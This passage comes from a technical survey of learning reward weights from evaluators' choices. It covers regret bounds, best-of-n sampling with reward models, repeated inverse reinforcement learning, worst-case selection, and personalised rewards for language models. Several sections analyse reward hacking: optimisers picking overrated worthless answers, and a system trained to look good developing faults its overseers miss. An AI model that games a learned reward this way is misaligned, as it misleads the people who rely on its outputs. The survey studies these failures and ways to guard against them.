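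The tests at scale j split a starting weight of 1/2^j equally, so the starting weights sum to one. The learner takes a weighted vote by adding up the weights of the tests each option passes, across all scales, and recommends the option with the largest total. It then updates the weights by the same rule as before. A test's weight drops to zero if the evaluator's choice fails the test, and doubles if the evaluator's choice passes it but the learner's recommendation fails it.

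**The proof.** Scale all rewards so that no gap exceeds 1.

1. The total weight never increases, for the same reason as in the finite case.
2. At each scale, some representative h lies within ε_j of the true reward. The evaluator's choice has a true gap of zero, so its gap under h is at most ε_j and the test survives every round.
3. If the learner's recommendation passes this test, its true gap is at most ε_j + ε_j = 1/2^j. So whenever the learner loses more than 1/2^j, the recommendation fails and the test's weight doubles.
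4. The test starts with weight 1/(2^j N(ε_j)) and can't exceed the total of one. The learner therefore loses more than 1/2^j in at most log₂ N(ε_j) + j rounds.
5. This limit holds at every scale at once. Losses between 1/2^j and twice that amount form a layer of thickness 1/2^j, so the total loss is at most the sum over j of (1/2^j) · (log₂ N(ε_j) + j).

The sum is finite if N(ε) grows no faster than (A/ε)^d for some constant A. Each halving of the loss then allows only d + 1 more rounds, while the thickness of the layer halves. Adding up the layers gives a total loss of at most

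d (log₂ A + 3) + 2,

however many rounds there are.

### Linear, low-rank and neural rewards

For linear rewards with weights and options of length at most one, Dewasurendra's bound is about 9.2d + 6. Efficient methods for linear rewards have since achieved bounds of order √d, so the voting rule is now mainly useful for the other classes it covers.

A low-rank reward scores combinations of two lists of features, such as m features of a user and n features of a film. A full table of weights has mn entries, but a table of rank r can be described by about r(m + n) numbers, which is much smaller than mn when the rank is low. The regret is also of order r(m + n). A learner that ignores the low rank and treats the table as one long vector of weights has a smaller regret bound, using the later result of Gupta and colleagues. That bound is 12.75√(mn), which is smaller for every rank because √(mn)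 is never more than half of m + n.

Neural networks are a real extension. For a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, the bound is

G { p [ log₂(1 + 4BRS^(L−1)√L / G) + 3 ] + 2 }.

Here p is the number of weights in the network, L the number of layers and G the largest possible gap. B limits the length of the vector of all weights, R the length of the inputs, and S how much any layer can stretch its input. For 600 weights in two layers, with B = 10, S = 2 and R = G = 1, the total loss is at most about 5,900. A learner can lose at most 1 per round, so even the worst learner would stay within this bound for about 5,900 rounds. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful about a network like the one Katz and colleagues trained on 70 comparisons. For a billion weights, the bound exceeds three billion.

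Some dependence on the number of parameters is unavoidable. Dewasurendra constructs a class with d parameters in which every learner has a worst-case expected loss of at least d/2.

### Evaluators who err, and a test on film ratings

When the evaluator errs, the method widens the tolerances and replaces doubling and deletion by gentler changes. A test's weight grows by a factor of 1 + γ if the learner's recommendation fails it, and shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ if the evaluator's choice fails it. For any η between 0 and 1, suitable settings keep the total loss against the best options at or below

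(1 + η) Δ_T + a term of order (d log(A/η) + log(1/η))/η.

The learner therefore loses only slightly more than the evaluator gives up, plus an amount that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. A smaller η reduces the learner's loss from the evaluator's errors but increases this added amount.

Dewasurendra tested the method on MovieLens, a public dataset of 100,000 film ratings. A standard model represented each film by two learned features plus a general score, and each user by two weights. For the ten users with the most ratings, the learner was given everything except the direction of the two weights. It recommended one film from each of 256 menus of ten, and was then given the film on the menu that the user had rated highest.

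| Method | Average total loss by the fitted reward |
|---|---|
| The user's highest-rated films | 14.8 |
| A learner that keeps one weight vector | 7.7 |
| The voting rule | 3.5 |

The voting rule did better than the users' own ratings in all ten cases and better than the single weight vector in seven. All ten runs together took under two seconds. The fitted model defines the true reward here, so that reward is guaranteed to be in the learner's class. When a user gives a higher rating to a film that the model scores lower, the experiment treats this as the user's mistake, but the user may equally care about something the two features leave out. The result therefore supports the theorem about errors, but gives little evidence of how well the recommendations match people's tastes.

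### What the richer classes cost

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of tests grows exponentially with d. With ten linear weights and 1,000 rounds, the standard estimate of the covering number allows for about 10³⁸ tests. The film experiment was fast because it had only one unknown angle, so it needed 4,810 tests per user. For such one-parameter classes, the number of tests grows only in proportion to T.

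The learner is also improper. The scores that the vote gives the options on a menu aren't a reward, because each option's gap depends on the other options. Adding a better option can change which tests the others pass. A developer who wants a reward model would still have to choose a single member of the class, and the regret bound doesn't cover that choice.

The class must also contain the true reward, or something close to it. Suppose the nearest member is a distance of ε away. The evaluator loses at most ε per round when measured by that member, so the bound for erring evaluators applies. Converting back to the true reward adds another ε, so the learner may lose slightly more than 2ε in every round. This loss is small when ε is small. In the politeness example, however, two answers can have the same accuracy and brevity while their true rewards differ by 0.6. Any reward based on the visible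 features scores them equally, so ε is at least 0.6, and the guarantee allows a loss of 1.2 per round when the maximum possible loss is 1.4.

Replacing the linear reward with a neural network on the same two features wouldn't lower that figure. It would make the problem harder to notice, because a flexible function of accuracy and brevity can fit many records that would leave a linear version space empty. A network that reads the full answers could represent politeness, but brevity and politeness would still explain the choices on the original menus equally well. Separating them requires showing the evaluator a menu on which they differ.

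## Using the inferred weights as a reward model

Low past regret protects a system trained on inferred weights only if past menus tested those weights in the directions the system now explores.

In the running example, suppose one learner sees the first menu a million times. It breaks at most one tie wrongly, losing at most 0.08, and never errs again, but its version space still runs from 0 to 45 degrees. Another learner sees only six menus (the two original ones and the four questions designed to halve the range) and narrows the range to about one degree. Both have low regret, but the first learner's weights could fail badly on a new kind of menu.

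### How far the system can reach

The simplest way to optimise a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. For the learner, these n answers are just one new menu, so the one-menu guarantee applies. Besbes and colleagues state it for menus whose options are at most a distance of 1 apart, where a learner that uses the circumcentre loses at most sin α. If the options that the system can reach have diameter D, meaning that the two furthest apart are a distance of D apart, dividing every feature by D gives a menu of diameter 1. The loss is therefore at most

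D sin α.

A single answer in the running example has features between 0 and 1, so D can't exceed 1.41. D can grow when rewards add up over time. If a system writes five answers in a row, each from a menu of diameter 1, the feature totals of two such runs can be 5 apart.

| Choices observed | α | Worst-case loss at D = 1 | Worst-case loss at D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first menu, a million times | 22.5° | 0.38 | 1.91 |
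| Both original menus | 9.2° | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Both menus and four designed questions | 0.6° | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If D rises from 1 to 5, the learner has to reduce α from 9.2 to 1.8 degrees to keep the worst-case loss at 0.16. With two features, this takes three more halving questions. With ten features, each halving takes nine comparisons, so the same reduction takes 27.

The bound overstates the loss for some sets of options. Suppose the reachable options fill a disc of radius 2.5, which also has a diameter of 5. The system picks the point on the edge that lies in the direction of the learned weights. If these are at an angle θ to the true weights, the loss is 2.5(1 − cos θ), which is only 0.03 at 9.2 degrees. The loss can reach 0.80 when there are only two options, far apart and nearly tied.

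Best-of-n sampling from a normal distribution behaves more like the disc. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, analyse a linear reward model that is right about some directions in feature space and wrong about others. By their formula, if answers vary equally in every direction, best-of-n achieves a share cos θ of the improvement that the true weights would achieve. With perfect weights, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 better. With weights that are 45 degrees off, the improvement is smaller by 0.45 standard deviations at n = 10 and by 0.95 at n = 1,000. This shortfall grows roughly as √(log n), but the true reward still rises with n. In experiments with real reward models, the true reward often falls as n increases, so something other than a wrong angle must be involved.

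### Learning across changing tasks

One way to test more directions is to keep changing the task. In the repeated inverse reinforcement learning of Amin and colleagues, an agent works for the same person on a series of tasks. Part of the person's reward, θ*, is the same in every task and covers such things as courtesy to pedestrians. The rest, R_t, is specific to the task, such as a reward for completing a parking manoeuvre, and the agent knows it. Each task has three steps:

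1. The agent sees the environment and R_t and proposes a policy.
2. The person checks whether this policy falls short of the best one, judged by θ* + R_t, by more than a tolerance ε.
3. If it does, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy. Otherwise the agent gets no demonstration.

The agent encloses the possible values of θ* in an ellipsoid and acts as if its centre, c, were the truth. Let δ be the difference in features between the demonstrated policy and the proposed one. By the same argument as in the cutting game, with R_t cancelling out, a mistake implies that

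(θ* − c)·δ > ε,

so the agent can cut the ellipsoid through its centre without losing θ*. The cut also spares every candidate whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones. Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), and the spared region limits how far it can shrink. If every weight is between −1 and 1 and the sizes of an option's features add up to at most 1, the agent makes at most

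2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks there are. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 1,065. An adversary can force any learner to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

This limits the number of large losses but doesn't guarantee that the agent learns θ*. If the environment is fixed but the agent can choose R_t, the agent can move the tipping points and learn more from the same options. How accurately it can learn θ* then depends on how much the options vary in the direction where they vary least.

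If the agent can also design the environment, seven demonstrations are enough to find every state's reward to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states. In each state, the agent lets the person either stay forever or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. The person stays if θ* + R_t is positive in that state and leaves if it is negative. One demonstration therefore shows whether this sum is positive or negative in every state, and the agent then adjusts R_t to halve the range of possible rewards for each state.

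The most relevant result for a reward model is that the person can stop supervising once no possible task could cause another mistake, because every weight is then within ε of the truth. An agent that has to take whatever tasks come can't guarantee that it will ever meet this condition. A long run without mistakes is much weaker evidence that the weights are accurate, because the tasks may have been similar.

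The protocol also relies on the person to recognise a bad policy. Amin and colleagues say that a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but less convincing for a system whose training rewards it for looking good, because such a system may develop the faults that the person overlooks.

### Small average errors and large losses

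Most reward models for language are neural networks, which have no uncertainty angle. Developers usually check them by their average error on held-out data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that they should instead be judged by the value of the policy that the learned reward leads to.

A reward model with a low average error can still often select bad answers when it chooses among many samples. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one worthless kind, which it gives the top score of 1. The language model writes this kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, so the average squared error is only 0.0001. A system that returns its first answer returns a worthless one 0.01 per cent of the time. This rises to 1 per cent with best-of-100 sampling and 63 per cent with best-of-10,000, although the reward model's average error is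 the same in all three cases.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. They compare a system with some better policy that it is trying to match. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers, and let C measure how unusual the better policy's answers are for that language model. If the better policy always gives an answer that the language model writes one time in 100, then C is 100. For every method of selecting answers, and every C of at least 16 that the language model allows, there is a case where the system falls short of the better policy by at least

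¼ · √(C ε²).

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25. The formula resembles D sin α, with ε measuring the learner's uncertainty and √C measuring the optimiser's reach.

They also prove that best-of-n sampling gets worse once n passes a critical value. Their alternative limits how much the system can raise an answer's probability relative to the original language model. It achieves the best possible guarantee in their setting, and its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

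In their reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) object to measuring reward models by squared error. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer scores highest, and comparisons don't directly reveal a numerical reward. They instead measure how often the learned reward puts two ordinary answers in the wrong order, and judge a system by its win rate, how often the evaluator would prefer its answer to an ordinary one. By this standard, best-of-n is optimal if the developer chooses n well.

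The danger remains despite this reply, since Sriraman and Block agree that a large n can still lead to reward hacking. They propose a modified version that prevents it. They also show that ordering most pairs correctly doesn't guarantee a small loss of expected reward. Win rate is a poor measure of safety for a similar reason, because a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one both count as one defeat.

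Whether more samples help depends on the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n as a competition between the upper tails of the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The scores of correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers score higher on average, but among answers that score above 4, incorrect ones outnumber correct ones by about 17 to 1. A system that draws enough samples will therefore nearly always return an incorrect answer.

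*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same problem during training. Developers fit a reward model to answers from the initial system, but training then changes the kinds of answers the system writes. The paper proposes refitting the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current answers. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting would not change a version space, because every comparison is a strict test regardless of its weight, so only new comparisons could narrow the remaining range of reward weights.

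### Choosing the option with the best worst case

A learner that has a version space can take its uncertainty into account directly. It gives each option the lowest reward that any surviving weighting assigns to it, then picks the option for which this worst case is best:

max over options x of the min over w in V of w·x.

After two observed menus, the terse answer (0.3, 0.9) is a more cautious choice than the long one (0.8, 0.1). Its worst case is 0.67, at 26.6 degrees, compared with 0.64, at 45 degrees, for the long answer. As before, this choice could lose at most 0.09.

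*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to whole policies. In its example, an expert takes a route that is worth 100 under one possible reward and 70 under another. A second route is worth 90 under both. If the expert's route can be worth up to 25 less than the best one, both rewards fit the expert's behaviour. The cautious learner takes the second route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70 but gives up 10 if the first reward is the true one.

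The example depends on allowing for errors by the expert. If the expert never errs, the expert's route is the best one under every reward that fits the observed choices, so it also has the best worst case. A strict version-space learner therefore becomes cautious only when it faces a new menu.

They tested the rule on simulated grids. An expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that included a fifth type. The learner avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. Because the weight on the new terrain could have been as low as −1, the learner would have avoided it even if it had been the best on the map, which is the main drawback of assuming the worst about anything unfamiliar.

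More evidence reduces that drawback. In another test, a cart had to balance a pole between a blue block and a yellow one, and the learner didn't know what would happen if the cart passed either. When the learner had demonstrations only from an expert who had faced the blue block and moved away from it, it kept clear of both blocks. After it also received demonstrations from an expert who had moved towards the yellow block, it used more of the space on that side.

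The worst case depends on where the feature scales start. Suppose the developer scores brevity from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1. Under any given weighting, every answer's reward rises by the same amount, so the evaluator's choices and the version space stay the same. But the rise is larger under weightings that favour brevity. The worst case becomes 1.12 for the terse answer and 1.21 for the long one, so the cautious learner switches to the long answer. A developer can avoid this by measuring every option against a fixed reference, such as an answer the evaluator has already approved, and maximising the worst-case improvement over it. Minimising the maximum regret, as in the method of Boutilier and colleagues, also avoids it.

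Mixing options can raise the guaranteed reward. With the original scales, a system that gives the terse answer 41 per cent of the time and the long one otherwise has an average reward of at least 0.72 under every surviving weighting, compared with 0.67 for the terse answer alone. The practical algorithm in the 2018 paper also returns a mixture. It repeatedly finds a good policy for the weights chosen so far and the worst weights for the policies chosen so far, adding random noise each time. After T repetitions, the average of the policies has a worst-case reward within order d²/√T of the best possible.

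Neural reward models need a substitute for the version space. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network tends to make larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. In their linear model, the shortfall then stays below a fixed limit as n grows. They tested the method with a small language model on two sets of maths problems and one set of general reasoning problems, using up to 512 samples per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

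| Selection by | GSM8K (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | BigBench-Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on the reasoning problems fell almost to zero as the number of samples grew. The penalty prevented most of the decline, although its network had trained only on GSM8K. But on two of the three benchmarks the penalty did better without the reward model, so the learned scores were making the selection worse there. The penalty also measures only how unusual an answer looks, so it can't detect a common kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

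### Personal rewards for language models

The closest practice in language models is to learn a separate reward for each user. When developers pool everyone's comparisons, a user who prefers formal answers and one who prefers casual answers can cancel out, leaving a reward that suits neither. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, represent a user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards that all users share:

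r(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, the φ's are the base rewards and the λ's are the user's weights. This is a linear reward with the base rewards as features. A neural network learns these features from many users' comparisons, so nobody has to list them by hand. For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and the learner infers only the weights.

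The learner shows the user two answers at a time to compare, choosing the pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain. It then uses the estimated weights to steer a language model's answers without retraining the model.

Much of the evidence comes from simulated users. In one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two traits such as a preference for concise or formal answers. The table shows how often personalised answers beat the original model's answers, with a language model again as the judge.

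| Method | After 5 comparisons | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted base rewards | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Pluralistic alignment (PAL) | 56% | 59% | 61% |

On average, 15 carefully chosen comparisons were as useful as more than 40 random ones. On PRISM, a dataset with about 1,500 users from around the world, personalised answers won 80 per cent of the time after ten comparisons, while answers based on instructions the users had written themselves won 62 per cent. The researchers had to add simulated judgements to this dataset as well, because its real users rarely judged the same answers.

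They also ran a study with 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons for the learner and then 15 more as a test. Participants preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's standard ones 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). This is the strongest evidence that the method works for people, especially since the base rewards came entirely from simulated users. But the study measured whether people liked the answers, and the system made only moderate changes to answers that were already good, so it doesn't show what happens when a system optimises the inferred reward hard.

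Ten comparisons aren't enough to estimate every user's weights accurately. On PRISM, adding more than about six base rewards brought little improvement. With six weights that can be positive or negative, ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 estimates, so some users must be at least 17 degrees from their estimate even if nobody gives a wrong answer. The loss for such a user could be 0.29 at D = 1 and 1.4 at D = 5. Knowing which tastes are common helps with most users, but it doesn't guarantee a close estimate for someone with unusual tastes.

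Shenfeld and colleagues fit the weights by regularised logistic regression under the Bradley–Terry model instead of using a version space, so a contradictory answer shifts the estimate without ruling out any weights. Their closest equivalent to a version space is a confidence ellipsoid that contains the true weights with high probability. The learner uses the ellipsoid to choose questions, but optimises its responses for the single best estimate. The guaranteed size of the ellipsoid grows exponentially with the number of weights, so it gives no useful limit on the loss.

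Later systems are also probabilistic, and none of them keeps the set of all weights that fit a user's choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe, a 2025 method that fits shared base rewards and personal weights by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of fit to create a simulated jury, with personal weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) extends the approach by modelling uncertainty.

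*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) comes closer, because it computes a full probability distribution over a user's weights. It then merges copies of a language model, each trained on a different reward, in proportion to the distribution's average weights. Averaging discards most of the information about uncertainty. When the reward is linear, an option's expected reward is its reward under the average weights, so a system that maximises expected reward makes the same choice whether the distribution around that average is narrow or wide. To act more carefully when the weights are less certain, the system would have to penalise uncertainty or consider the worst case.

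A developer could save each user's comparisons and add the linear-programme check described earlier, with the base rewards as features. If users' answers are noisy, the developer would have to allow for some wrong ones, which widens the range. After only ten comparisons, the check would probably leave many rankings open, and the system could then fall back on its standard answer or ask the user.
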